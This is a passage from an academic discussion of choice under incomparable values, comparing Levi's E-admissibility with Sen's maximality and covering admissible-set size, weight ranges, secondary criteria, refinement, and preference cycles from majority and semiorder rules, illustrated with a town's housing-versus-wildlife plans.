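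Which options are admissible depends heavily on which evaluations are permissible. If the town could judge plans only by housing alone or by wildlife alone, even a plan scoring 9 on both would be inadmissible, because it would lose to A on housing and to B on wildlife. Levi avoids this result by holding that every weighted average of two permissible evaluations is also permissible.

Levi gives several reasons. A weighted average keeps every comparison on which the original evaluations agree, including comparisons between lotteries over the options, and in cases like George and Tony's only weighted averages do so. Ruling one out would settle something the parties had agreed to leave open. Levi also thinks that probability and value judgements are neither true nor false. If two people agree that one of two factual claims is true, they have no third possibility to consider, but George and Tony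 have no such reason to think that one of their starting points must be right.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found a difficulty with this. They proved that when two people disagree about both probabilities and values, any average that gives weight to both of their expected utilities fails to preserve something they agree on. Levi replies that probabilities and values should be averaged separately. George and Tony would then also consider George's probabilities with Tony's values, and Tony's probabilities with George's values. Levi's critics accept E-admissibility but not the requirement to include all the averages. The difficulty doesn't affect the town, because it knows what each plan will score.

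### The second-worst argument

Levi also includes the averages because they give what he sees as the right verdict on compromises. He assigns each person's favourite option a value of 1 and their least favourite a value of 0. The middle option is "second worst" if both people value it at less than 0.5, which puts it closer to their worst option than to their best.

If George's evaluation has a weight of α and Tony's has a weight of 1 − α, then staying the course is worth α and cutting and running is worth 1 − α, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more. Phased withdrawal is worth a weighted average of two numbers below 0.5, so it is never best. If instead both people value it at 0.5 or more, then equal weights make it at least as good as either alternative, and it is admissible.

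A middle option is admissible if its two values add up to at least 1, and inadmissible otherwise. Levi's conclusion that it is inadmissible exactly when it is second worst isn't quite right. Suppose George values phased withdrawal at 0.1 and Tony values it at 0.6. It isn't second worst, because Tony puts it closer to his best option than to his worst. But with equal weights it is worth only 0.35, while each alternative is worth 0.5. Other weights don't make it admissible either, because moving weight towards one person always raises the value of that person's favourite more than it raises the value of the middle option.

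Plan C fails this test. It scores 4 out of 10 on each value, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two scores add up to only 0.8. We can also see this from the totals, where w is the weight on housing and 1 − w is the weight on wildlife.

| Weight on housing | A | B | C | D | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10w | 10(1 − w) | 4 | 3 | A or B |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A and B |
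| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A |

The totals for A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and C never wins. But if the choice is only between A and C, C wins when w is below 0.4, and if it is only between B and C, C wins when w is above 0.6. Levi's rule therefore permits C against A alone and against B alone, but forbids it when all three are available.

This breaks expansion consistency, which requires that an option admissible in each of two menus remain admissible when the menus are combined. Maximality always satisfies this condition, because if nothing on either menu is better than C, nothing on the combined menu is.

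Conflicts of belief can produce the same pattern. Stewart describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One bet pays $3 on red or blue, another pays $3 on red or yellow, and a third option pays $1.50 for certain. The expected values of the two bets always add to $4, so at least one of them is worth $2 or more. The certain $1.50 is therefore inadmissible when both bets are available, although it is admissible against either one alone.

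### Coin tosses and balance

A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on each value, so the toss dominates C. In games, adding coin tosses removed an equilibrium for the same reason. Seamus Bradley points out that once a menu includes all such mixtures, maximality and Levi's rule permit the same options. The two rules treat C differently only when the town cannot toss a coin or leaves the toss off the menu. Bradley thinks it odd to reject an option because of mixtures that aren't available.

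Most choosers can toss a coin, so this reply may not save C in practice. A better defence of C is that the coin toss may not be better than C. The toss gives the town either a site with no wildlife or a site with no homes, never 5 points on each value. A town that wants some of both might judge each outcome by its lower score. A and B are then worth 0, so a toss between them is also worth 0, and C is the best option because it is worth 4.

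Levi's first argument rules out this way of judging. The coin toss ranks above C on housing alone and on wildlife alone, but judging by the lower score puts C above the coin toss. So the argument works only if the town accepts that the coin toss is better than C, and a town that cares about balance has a reason not to. Chang has a similar worry about dominance, that values may form wholes in which proportion matters.

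The town might also decide that its scores don't measure how much each extra point matters. If the first few homes matter most, 4 points of housing may be worth more than half as much as 10, and the same could be true of wildlife. C would then be admissible under Levi's rule, even though its rank on each value would stay the same.

### The dispute between Levi and Sen

Maximality rejects an option if a single rival is better under every weighting, while Levi's rule rejects it if each weighting makes some rival better, even if the rival is not always the same one. Both rules reject plan D, because C beats it under every weighting. Only Levi's rule rejects C, because A beats it under some weightings and B under the others, but no single plan beats it under all of them.

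Levi thinks maximality is too lax. He usually favours weak standards of rationality, because people who disagree are more likely to share them, but he warns that they can be too weak. He names Sen and Peter Walley among those whose rule permits options that no permissible evaluation ranks first.

Sen requires only that the chosen option "cannot be bettered". The town judges neither A nor B better than C, so it may choose C. Someone who objects to C can say that A or B must be better on any given weighting, but can't say which of them the town should have built instead. Sen's rule also requires less of the town, which has to compare the options but doesn't have to decide which weightings are permissible.

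Levi's argument is more persuasive if the town is still deciding on the weights, because the town can then see in advance that it would reject C whichever weights it chose. If the town has concluded that no exchange rate is correct, it has no future judgement to anticipate. In Sen's terms, Levi's rule fits tentative incompleteness better than assertive incompleteness. But Levi would apply the rule to both, because on his view the permissible evaluations already express what the agent values.

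Seamus Bradley defends maximality by comparing it with stricter rules. He imagines a coin of unknown bias and two bets. The first wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Under Levi's rule, a person may decline either bet if it is the only one offered, but must accept one if both are offered. Bradley objects that this violates expansion consistency. Levi's supporters can answer that the person could choose between the bets by tossing a fair coin and expect to gain £2.50 whatever the first coin's bias, so declining both would be a mistake.

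Levi's rule also permits some options that look plainly bad. Bradley compares a bet that pays £1 if the next toss is heads with one that pays £1 only if the next ten are all heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. The second bet looks much worse, but it is slightly better if the coin is almost certain to land heads or almost certain to land tails, so both rules permit it. Similarly, a plan that scores 9 on both values doesn't dominate plan A, and it wouldn't exclude A under Levi's rule either, because A still has the highest total when the weight on housing is above 0.9.

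Levi suggests choosing among the admissible options by comparing their worst cases. A further problem is that adding an option can then change the choice between two others. If only A and C are available, both are admissible, and the town chooses C because its total never falls below 4, while A's can fall to 0. If B is added, C becomes inadmissible. A and B can both fall to 0, so the town may now choose A, which it rejected before. Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak.

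A rule based on regret gives another strange result. It picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The town would choose either A or B over C in a two-way choice, but would choose C from all three, because C could then fall short by at most 6 points, while A and B could each fall short by 10.

Bradley concludes that a choice has to be maximal to be rational, but that being maximal may not be enough. His argument is a good reason not to treat Levi's rule as an obvious improvement on maximality. It doesn't show that C is a good choice, and someone who finds the second-worst argument convincing could accept that expansion consistency sometimes fails.

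### Maximal options and completed rankings

A completion of a ranking adds the missing comparisons and keeps all the existing ones. Nishimura and Ok (2024), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, give an example with four options. Someone ranks a above a₁ and a₁ above a₂, but cannot rank x against any of them. Of the seven completions, five put a alone at the top, one puts x alone at the top, and one ties a and x for first place. So a and x are each best under at least one completion, and they are also the two maximal options in the original ranking.

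Likewise, for any transitive ranking of a finite menu, the maximal options are exactly those that are best under some completion. The construction used for Bade's theorem can put any maximal option at the top of a completion. No other option can be best, because it is strictly worse than something on the menu and completions keep every strict comparison.

Plan C is maximal, so some completion must rank it first. This is compatible with Levi's finding that C never wins, which applies only to rankings that come from weighing the two scores. There are 31 complete rankings of the four plans that keep C above D, and C is first or tied for first in 20 of them. Weighing the scores produces only 11 of the 31, and C is not first in any of those. For example, a ranking that puts C first, A second, B third and D last is a valid completion, but it doesn't match any weighted total.

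Levi's evaluations are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose C scored 6 on both values instead of 4. The order of the plans on each value would be the same, so C would still dominate only D, and the possible completions would not change. But C would now have the highest total when the weights are equal, so Levi's rule would permit it. Levi considers this sensitivity an advantage of using sets of evaluations rather than a single incomplete ranking.

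Stewart reports a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski about rules that take several complete rankings and permit any option that is best under at least one of them. On finite menus, these are exactly the rules that meet two conditions: an admissible option stays admissible when other options are removed, and removing only inadmissible options makes nothing else admissible. Levi's rule meets both conditions, and so does maximality when the ranking is transitive. Maximality uses every completion of the ranking, while Levi's rule uses only those that come from permissible evaluations.

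### Strong maximality

Richard Bradley argues that incomplete rankings need not be transitive, because transitivity can force people to compare options they have no basis for comparing. His example is a teacher who ranks three students by their ranges of marks.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked because neither is clearly better at either subject. A transitive ranking would put Ann above Carol.

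Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality lets her give it to Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley objects that she can't give it to Bob, whom Ann beats, and that equally good candidates should be admissible or inadmissible together. He proposes a rule called strong maximality, which works by elimination:

1. Remove every option that is worse than another option on the menu.
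2. Remove every option that is equally as good as one already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

The teacher removes Bob first and then Carol, which leaves Ann. When a ranking is transitive, the second step never removes anything new, so the rule permits the same options as maximality. The town's ranking is transitive, so strong maximality permits A, B and C.

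Unlike maximality, strong maximality can reject every option on a finite menu that has no cycle of strict betterness. Suppose again that a is better than b, b and c are equally good, and c and a are equally good. Maximality permits a and c. Strong maximality removes b because a is better, then c because it is only as good as b, and then a because it is only as good as c. Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option on a finite menu if the ranking meets Suzumura's condition, which excludes any chain of "at least as good as" from a worse option back to a better one. If the ranking breaks the condition, the rule will reject every option on some menu.

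Suzumura also proved that a ranking has a completion if and only if it meets his condition. Every completion of the teacher's ranking keeps Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, so it must put Ann above Carol. More generally, an option that the procedure removes can't be best under any completion, and an option that survives is best under at least one. Strong maximality therefore extends the result about completed rankings to rankings that meet Suzumura's condition but aren't transitive.

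Like Levi's rule, the rule can break expansion consistency. Carol is admissible against Ann alone and against Bob alone, but not when all three are candidates. Bradley's example also relies on the teacher calling Bob and Carol equal. A pluralist would probably say that two students who are each better at a different subject are unranked. Carol's position would then no longer depend on Bob's, and strong maximality would let the teacher give her the prize.

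## How large does the admissible set become, and can it be narrowed?

Maximality leaves a town at least one plan on any finite menu where strict betterness has no cycle, but it can also leave a great many. If the rule excluded hardly anything on an ordinary menu, the town's values would give it almost no guidance, and Levi would be right to call the rule too lax.

### Counting undominated options

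Mathematicians know the average size of the set for a simple case, in which n options get independent random scores on k values and no two options tie on any value. Write E(n, k) for the expected number of options that no other option dominates. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, built it up one value at a time:

- E(n, 1) = 1
- E(n, k) = E(1, k − 1)/1 + E(2, k − 1)/2 + … + E(n, k − 1)/n

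The first line holds because exactly one option comes top when there is one value and no ties. The second line follows from listing the options from best to worst on the last value. Only options higher on the list can dominate the option in place i, and they already beat it on the last value, so it survives if it is undominated among the first i options on the other k − 1 values. On average, E(i, k − 1) of these i options are undominated on those values, and each is equally likely to be one of them because the scores are independent. The option in place i therefore survives with probability E(i, k − 1)/i, and adding up these probabilities for the whole list gives the expected number of survivors.

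| Options on the menu | 1 value | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values | 5 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 76.5 | 157.5 |

The number of undominated options grows much more slowly than the menu. With five values, on average about 81% of the options on a menu of 10 are undominated, but only 16% on a menu of 1,000. For very large menus, *Maxima in hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) approximates the average number of undominated options as (log n)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!, where n is the number of options, k is the number of values and log is the natural logarithm. The approximation is poor for smaller menus. For 100 options and five values, it gives about 19, less than half the true figure.

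Adding values to a fixed menu has a much stronger effect. With ten independent values, one option dominates another only if it is better on all ten, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. In a menu of 100 options, the chance that at least one of the other 99 dominates a given option is below 10%, so a town with no way to trade off these values would be left with more than 90 options on average.

In practice, an option's scores on different values are seldom independent. If two values rank the options in the same order, the top option dominates all the others. If they rank them in opposite orders, no option dominates another, so all are admissible. This would happen if every plan divided the same field between houses and meadow, because more houses would mean less meadow. Weaker positive correlations usually shrink the admissible set, and weaker negative ones usually enlarge it. A town that cared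 about wildlife and flood protection, which both benefit from open ground, would probably have fewer undominated plans than the table suggests.

Developers may also screen out some plans before the town sees them. A firm that knows what the town values has little reason to submit a plan dominated by another of its own, so nearly every plan that reaches the council may be undominated. In that case, a large admissible set doesn't show that the town's values were no help in choosing, because firms had already used them to rule out worse plans.

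### When another value makes the set smaller

Adding a value can remove an option from the undominated set only if that option tied with another on every old value. Suppose a plan is undominated on the old values, but a rival dominates it once the town adds a new one. The rival must be at least as good on every old value. It can't have been better on any of them, or it would have dominated the plan already, so the two plans must have had identical scores on the old values.

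For example, suppose the architects produce a cheaper version of plan A with the same scores, 10 on housing and 0 on wildlife. As long as the town considers only housing and wildlife, both versions are admissible. If it adds low cost as a third value, the cheaper version dominates the original.

Ties are common when scores are coarse. Suppose a council marks 100 plans as pass or fail on each criterion, and each mark is as random as a coin toss. With two criteria, about 25 plans pass both. These plans form the admissible set, because they tie with one another and dominate all the rest. A third criterion cuts the set to 12 or 13 plans. The set starts to grow again once there are so many criteria that no plan passes them all.

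This fits the earlier result that deleting comparisons can only enlarge the maximal set. Adding a value usually deletes strict comparisons, because a plan that was worse on every old value may be better on the new one. But it adds a strict comparison between plans that were tied.

### Ranges of weights

Even a small admissible set may contain several options, and the agent can carry out only one. When an AI system is meant to respect several human values at once, engineers sometimes have it keep the whole Pareto frontier, the set of undominated options. Austin Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that this only postpones the difficulty, because the system must pick one option when it acts. He sees three ways to pick and objects to each. He thinks that weighting the values implicitly brings back the common measure that pluralists reject, choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim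 to be following human values, and asking a human to decide is impractical for a system that makes very many decisions.

His three possibilities leave out many intermediate cases. A town can limit how housing trades off against wildlife without settling on one exchange rate. For example, it might decide that the weight on housing lies between 0.45 and 0.55, with the rest on wildlife. A point of housing is then worth between about 0.8 and 1.2 points of wildlife. The town can rank one plan above another if the first plan's total is at least as high under every weight in the range and higher under some. Totals change in a straight line as the weight changes, so the town only needs to compare the plans at the two ends of the range.

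| Weight on housing | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

With weights between 0.45 and 0.55, A and B both beat C and D at each end of the range, but neither beats the other at both ends, so A and B are admissible. With weights between 0.55 and 0.70, A has the highest total at both ends and is the only admissible plan. Levi and Sen no longer disagree about plan C in either case, because a single rival beats C under every weight the town allows.

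If the town is choosing from a finite number of plans, narrowing the range of weights can't rule them all out, because the plan with the highest total under any weight strictly inside the range always remains admissible.

The town can check how much the result depends on a limit such as 0.45, which may seem just as arbitrary as a single exact weight. Either limit of the first range could move by 0.04 without changing the result. A is the only admissible plan under any range that starts at 0.5 or higher, unless the range is just the single weight 0.5. So to choose A, the town only needs to judge that a point of housing matters at least as much as a point of wildlife.

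A range of weights is still a partial common measure, as Spizzirri could point out, so people who think the values at stake should have no exchange rate at all can't use one to narrow the set. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, mention Kantian theories of this kind, on which putting a price on a rational agent violates that agent's dignity. But many pluralists object only to a single exact exchange rate, and they can consistently use a range.

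### Secondary criteria

When an agent's main values leave several options admissible, it can also apply second-order values to those options alone, and repeat the process if more than one still remains. Levi proposed this in work from 1990, which London and Mohseni summarise.

Suppose the town uses cost in this way, and plans A, B, C and D cost 9, 7, 6 and 2 million. If cost were a third value on the same footing as housing and wildlife, D would become admissible because it is the cheapest. But as a secondary criterion, cost applies only after the town has rejected D because C is better on both main values. The town then chooses C, the cheapest of the three remaining plans. If it used Levi's rule for the first stage, only A and B would remain, and it would choose B.

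The town does not need an exchange rate between housing and wildlife, but it must rank cost below both. It must be willing to pay four million more for C than for D, even though C is only slightly better on the main values. That is reasonable if cost is a minor matter, but hard to defend if the town is short of money.

The method can also make the choice between two plans depend on a third. Suppose the architects add a plan X that scores 5 on both values and costs 12 million. X dominates C, so the first stage now leaves A, B and X. The town builds B because it is the cheapest of these. Without X, the town would have chosen C over B, so adding a plan that it doesn't build reverses its choice between them.

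If the town compared the plans two at a time, its choices would form a cycle. It would choose C over B because C is cheaper, B over X because B is cheaper, and X over C because X is better on both values. The secondary criterion gives a definite answer only when the town applies it once to the whole admissible set.

### Confidence and the importance of a decision

People are surer of some comparisons than of others. Someone may be confident that they would sacrifice one life to save a hundred, less confident about one life for five, and quite unsure whether to save a gifted musician or a talented economist. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, uses these differences to decide which comparisons a person may rely on. The more important the decision, the more confident the person should be in the comparisons behind it.

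Hill represents each level of confidence by a set of complete rankings, with the smaller sets nested inside the larger ones. A person holds a comparison with a given level of confidence if every ranking in the corresponding set agrees on it. Larger sets contain more rankings that might disagree, so fewer comparisons hold across them. The more important the decision, the larger the set a person uses. How quickly the sets grow with importance depends on how cautious the person is.

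Suppose the town trusts a comparison for a minor decision if it holds for every housing weight between 0.55 and 0.70, but for a major decision requires it to hold for every weight between 0.45 and 0.70. For a minor decision, the town ranks A above everything else. For a major one, it still ranks A above C and D but can no longer rank A against B, because B has the higher total when the weight is below 0.5.

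Under maximality, raising the stakes therefore enlarges the admissible set from A alone to A and B. Under Hill's own rule, raising the stakes shrinks the set. The rule admits an option only if every ranking in the relevant set puts it first or joint first, so it permits A in the minor case and nothing in the major one. This again requires a best option, and Hill accepts that there may be none. He proves that if a person's choices follow this rule and it admits at least one option from every menu, a single complete ranking explains all the choices.

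Hill interprets an empty admissible set as a reason to defer. A secretary who makes many decisions on her employer's behalf may leave an unusually important one until he returns. An English judge has to give a verdict, but can declare a difficult case fit for appeal. When deferring is impossible, Hill recommends the option that the person is most confident in choosing, which we find by lowering the required confidence until some option comes out best. The town would then choose A even in the major case, where maximality also permits B.

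Hill's method works only if the person has a best option at some level of confidence, and Hill takes no position on whether rational people always have one. If Ashraf has finished reasoning and still can't rank saving Nineveh against saving a thousand people, lowering the stakes won't help him rank them, because lack of confidence wasn't what stopped him. The method is much better suited to people who lean one way but aren't sure they should.

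The advice to defer also doesn't account for what would be lost by waiting. If the land would stay derelict for another year, the town may do better to choose between A and B now. Hill offers his rule as only part of a theory of deferral, and suggests combining it with theories of the strategic reasons for keeping options open.

### Looking for a better option

An agent may have described its options too roughly. London and Mohseni tell of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Giving each the part they want is better for both than an ordinary division.

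London and Mohseni call this value refinement. In their model, the agent takes one option and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. They assume that the two versions might differ in value, but that the agent doesn't expect the distinction to change the option's value on average, since otherwise it should already have changed its estimate. Refinement benefits an agent with a single scale. Suppose an option worth 5 might split into two equally likely versions worth 7 and 3. Before the split, the agent could expect only the average of 5, but afterwards it can choose the version worth 7.

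London and Mohseni have a weaker result for an agent with two values and no exchange rate between them. Suppose one option is better on the first value and its rival is better on the second. Refining the first option may reveal a version that beats both the rival and the other version on both values, so the agent can choose it without weighing the values against each other. They prove that this happens with a probability above zero if the outcomes the agent considers possible include a whole region in which some version dominates in this way. They call this condition mild, since it fails only when the agent is certain that no such version exists.

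But a probability above zero may still be tiny, and the condition is not always so mild. Plan A scores 0 on wildlife. If 0 means no wildlife, no version of A can score less, and since the versions must average 0, they must all score 0. Refining A can then never produce a plan that matches B on wildlife. Likewise, refining B can never produce a plan that matches A on housing.

Plan C has more room for improvement. Suppose it leaves open where the houses will go, and two layouts are equally likely. The architects find that one scores 6 on housing and 7 on wildlife and the other scores 2 and 1, so C's score of 4 on each value is an average. The better layout replaces C among the undominated plans. It doesn't dominate A, which has more housing, or B, which has more wildlife, so three plans are still admissible. Unlike C, the better layout also meets Levi's standard, because with equal weights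 it scores 6.5 and A and B each score 5.

Refinement can also make the set larger. If one layout had scored 7 and 1 and the other 1 and 7, neither would dominate the other or D, which scores 3 on both values. All five plans would then be admissible, up from three. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement may add options without settling the conflict.

It also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round brings the same loss and a smaller expected gain than the last, an agent with a single scale should continue until the expected gain no longer makes up for the loss. A pluralist can't apply this rule directly, because the rule compares the gain and the loss on one scale.

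They conclude that pluralism need not lead to paralysis, but their theorem supports only the more limited claim that reflection sometimes removes a conflict between values. When it does, the agent escapes all three possibilities Spizzirri describes. If the conflict remains, the agent must narrow the set in some other way or choose from what is left.

### Can machine-learning agents represent unranked options?

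Designers of machine-learning agents usually handle several objectives by adding up weighted scores or by looking for options on the Pareto frontier. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that neither method represents incommensurability. Wang calls a choice hard when the agent prefers neither option but isn't indifferent between them, so the options are unranked in the sense used here.

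The objection to weighted sums is correct regardless of the size of the admissible set. A weighted sum is a single scale, so any two options on it are either ranked or equal. An agent that weighs housing and wildlife equally will therefore choose A+ over B, and its weighted sum cannot represent someone for whom the extra half point of housing does not decide the choice.

One of Wang's two objections to Pareto methods is that they may label too many choices as hard. The arithmetic supports this. If scores are independent and there are no ties, one option dominates another only if it wins on every value, so with k values dominance leaves a proportion 1 − 2/2ᵏ of pairs unranked. That is half of them with two values and about 94% with five. Many of these choices, such as the one between A and a plan that scores 9 on both values, aren't hard by any ordinary standard. Restricting the weights to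 a range settles many of them, including the choice between A and that plan if the weight on housing stays below 0.9.

Wang's other objection is that Pareto methods can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. This is true if an agent keeps only a list of undominated options. The list might contain A, B and an exact copy of A, without showing that A is equal to its copy but unranked against B. But the comparisons that produced the list do show this, because A and its copy have the same score on every value, while A and B each score higher on one. A small improvement also reveals the difference. If the copy gains half a point of housing, A drops off the list, but if B gains half a point of wildlife, A stays on it.

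Dominance does miss one kind of equality. Someone might judge a plan scoring 6 and 4 to be exactly as good as one scoring 5 and 5, but dominance leaves the two unranked because each is better on one value. Wang is right about cases like this, although a pluralist may think they are rare.

Wang proposes that the agent rank one option above another only when every weighting in a group does. With housing weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, all three weightings rank A and B above C and D, but they don't all rank A and B the same way. The agent can therefore recognise the choice between A and B as hard while treating the other comparisons as easy, which answers the objection that Pareto methods classify too many choices as hard. The agent still won't treat a plan that scores 6 and 4 as equal to one that scores 5 and 5, because their totals match only when the weights are equal, and the other two weightings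 rank them in opposite orders. With only two values, plans tie under two different weightings only if their scores are identical, so the group of weightings is no better than dominance at recognising ties.

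## What happens when comparisons run in a circle?

A finite menu is guaranteed to have a maximal option only if strict betterness has no cycles. Dominance never produces a cycle, and neither does a rule that ranks one option above another only when every permitted weighting agrees. But such rules can leave many pairs unranked, and an agent may want a rule that ranks more of them. Several natural rules do this, but they can produce cycles.

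### Letting most of the values decide

Suppose the town also needs a site for a school. It has four candidates, a, b, c and d (unrelated to the earlier plans), and judges them by safety, cost and access.

| Value | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | d | a | b | c |
| Cost | c | d | a | b |
| Access | a | b | c | d |

The town won't weigh these values against one another, so it goes by the majority: one site beats another if it scores higher on at least two of the three. Site a beats b on all three values, b beats c on safety and access, c beats d on cost and access, and d beats a on safety and cost. The comparisons run in a circle, so every site loses to another. No site is therefore maximal, and under Sen's rule the town may not choose any of them.

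The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with voters in place of values. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, set out a theory that predicts circular preferences when individuals judge by numerous criteria, and cited experiments that had found them. Since a utility scale cannot represent circular preferences, he argued that in many economic situations no such scale fits people's preferences even approximately.

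Four sites and three values make a small example. With enough values, majority rule can produce any cycle. McGarvey showed in 1953 how to construct a set of rankings that yields any given pattern of majority wins and losses, and *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) uses this construction in a proof.

A pluralist town can avoid this cycle. Each of the three rankings in the table is consistent, and the cycle appears because the town decides each pair of sites separately, with a different majority of values settling each one. If the town ranks the sites by dominance instead, it makes only one strict comparison, a above b, and a, c and d are all maximal. If it gives each site 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, a gets 6 points, d 5, c 4 and b 3. Neither method produces a cycle. The cycle itself isn't a contradiction, because the town never both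 affirms and denies that one site beats another.

### Ignoring small differences

With only two values, a majority has to be unanimous, but cycles can arise in another way. Suppose the town cares more about housing than wildlife but knows its housing scores are accurate only to about a point. If two plans differ by more than one point on housing, the town chooses the one with more housing. Otherwise it chooses the one with more wildlife.

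| Plan | Housing | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The town ranks x above y and y above z on wildlife, because each pair differs by only one point on housing. But x and z differ by two points on housing, so the town ranks z above x, which makes the ranking circular. None of the plans dominates another, so ranking by dominance alone would leave all three unranked.

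In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates, but goes by experience if their IQ scores are within three points of each other. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is a sensible way to treat unreliable scores, which makes it more troubling that it can produce a cycle.

Tversky tested whether people choose like this. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. He showed the chances only as shaded parts of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, he picked the eight whose first choices suggested the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of gambles.

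One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the smallest prize over the largest 85% of the time. If a gamble counts as preferred when a student chose it more than half the time, six of the eight students had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

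Tversky's rule is better evidence that a reasonable method can produce circular preferences than that people commonly have them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference. In later experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the circular pattern predicted by one variant of the rule.

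### Agreement on every value but one

Both rules sometimes rank one option above another that is better on some value. Majority rule ranks a above c although c is cheaper, and Tversky's rule can rank one plan above another that has more housing. An agent might try to avoid cycles by ranking one option above another only when the first is not worse on any value.

In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) shows that this isn't enough. Economists call an outcome a Pareto improvement when it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Under Sakamoto's "almost" version, one outcome is better than another if all but one person strictly prefer it and the remaining person does not prefer the other outcome. That person may be unable to rank the two outcomes, or may not exist in one of them. Sakamoto applies the same test to different aspects of one person's life,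 such as education, health and housing.

Suppose a planner can't rank a degree in electrical engineering against one in mechanical engineering when both graduates finished in the top 18% to 20%. The planner also can't rank poor eyesight against a stiff neck, or a flat in London against one of similar size in Boston. Within each type, a higher class rank, sharper sight, a greater range of movement and a larger flat are better.

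| Life | Education | Health | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electrical, top 19% | Eyesight 0.1 | London, 100 m² |
| 2 | Electrical, top 20% | Eyesight 0.07 | Boston, 110 m² |
| 3 | Mechanical, top 18% | Eyesight 0.05 | Boston, 105 m² |
| 4 | Mechanical, top 19% | Stiff neck, 70° | Boston, 100 m² |
| 5 | Mechanical, top 20% | Stiff neck, 65° | London, 110 m² |
| 6 | Electrical, top 18% | Stiff neck, 60° | London, 105 m² |

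Life 1 is better than life 2 on education and health, and the planner can't rank their housing. Life 2 is better than life 3 on health and housing, and the planner can't rank their education. Each life is better than the next in the same way, and life 6 is better than life 1. Going down the list, each value gets worse for two steps and then switches to a type that the planner can't compare with the previous one. The rule ranks each life above the next because it counts the two values that get worse and ignores the one that switches type.

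Unlike majority rule, this rule doesn't rank every pair. It leaves lives 1 and 3 unranked because the planner can compare them only on health. So a cycle can arise even when some pairs are unranked. Cycles come from ranking a pair when only some of the values support that ranking, without checking whether it fits with the other rankings. Dominance leaves all six lives unranked and permits choosing any of them.

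Sakamoto also points out that a very large majority may not prevent cycles. If there are 100 values and 100 options, and each value's ranking starts one place further along the same circular list, then each option beats the next on 99 of the 100 values.

Requiring a large majority can prevent cycles when the menu is small. No single value's ranking contains a cycle, so every value must go against at least one step of any cycle. With m options, a cycle has at most m steps. If fewer than 1/m of the values went against each step, at least one value would agree with every step, which is impossible. A majority of more than (m − 1)/m therefore always rules out cycles. For the four school sites, that means more than three quarters of the three values, so all three would have to agree.

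### Choosing from a cycle

Voting theorists have long needed rules that select something even when majorities run in a circle. The simplest is the top cycle, the smallest non-empty group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. This rule assumes every pair has a winner.

A finite menu always has a top cycle, which is the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group. The whole menu counts as such a group, since no options are outside it. Of any two such groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise each would have a member outside the other, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So there is always a smallest group, and it consists of the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins.

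School site a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. Each site is therefore connected to every other by a chain of wins, so the top cycle contains all four. It includes b even though a is better than b on safety, cost and access.

The top cycle can also be so large that it rules out almost nothing. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that when people vote by majority on options that vary along several dimensions, a chain of majority wins generally leads from almost any option to almost any other.

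A stricter rule keeps only the uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Site a covers b, because b beats only c, and a beats both b and c. Site d doesn't cover a, because a beats c and d does not. Only b is covered, so the uncovered set is a, c and d. Covering is transitive, so it can't run in a circle, and a finite menu always has at least one uncovered option.

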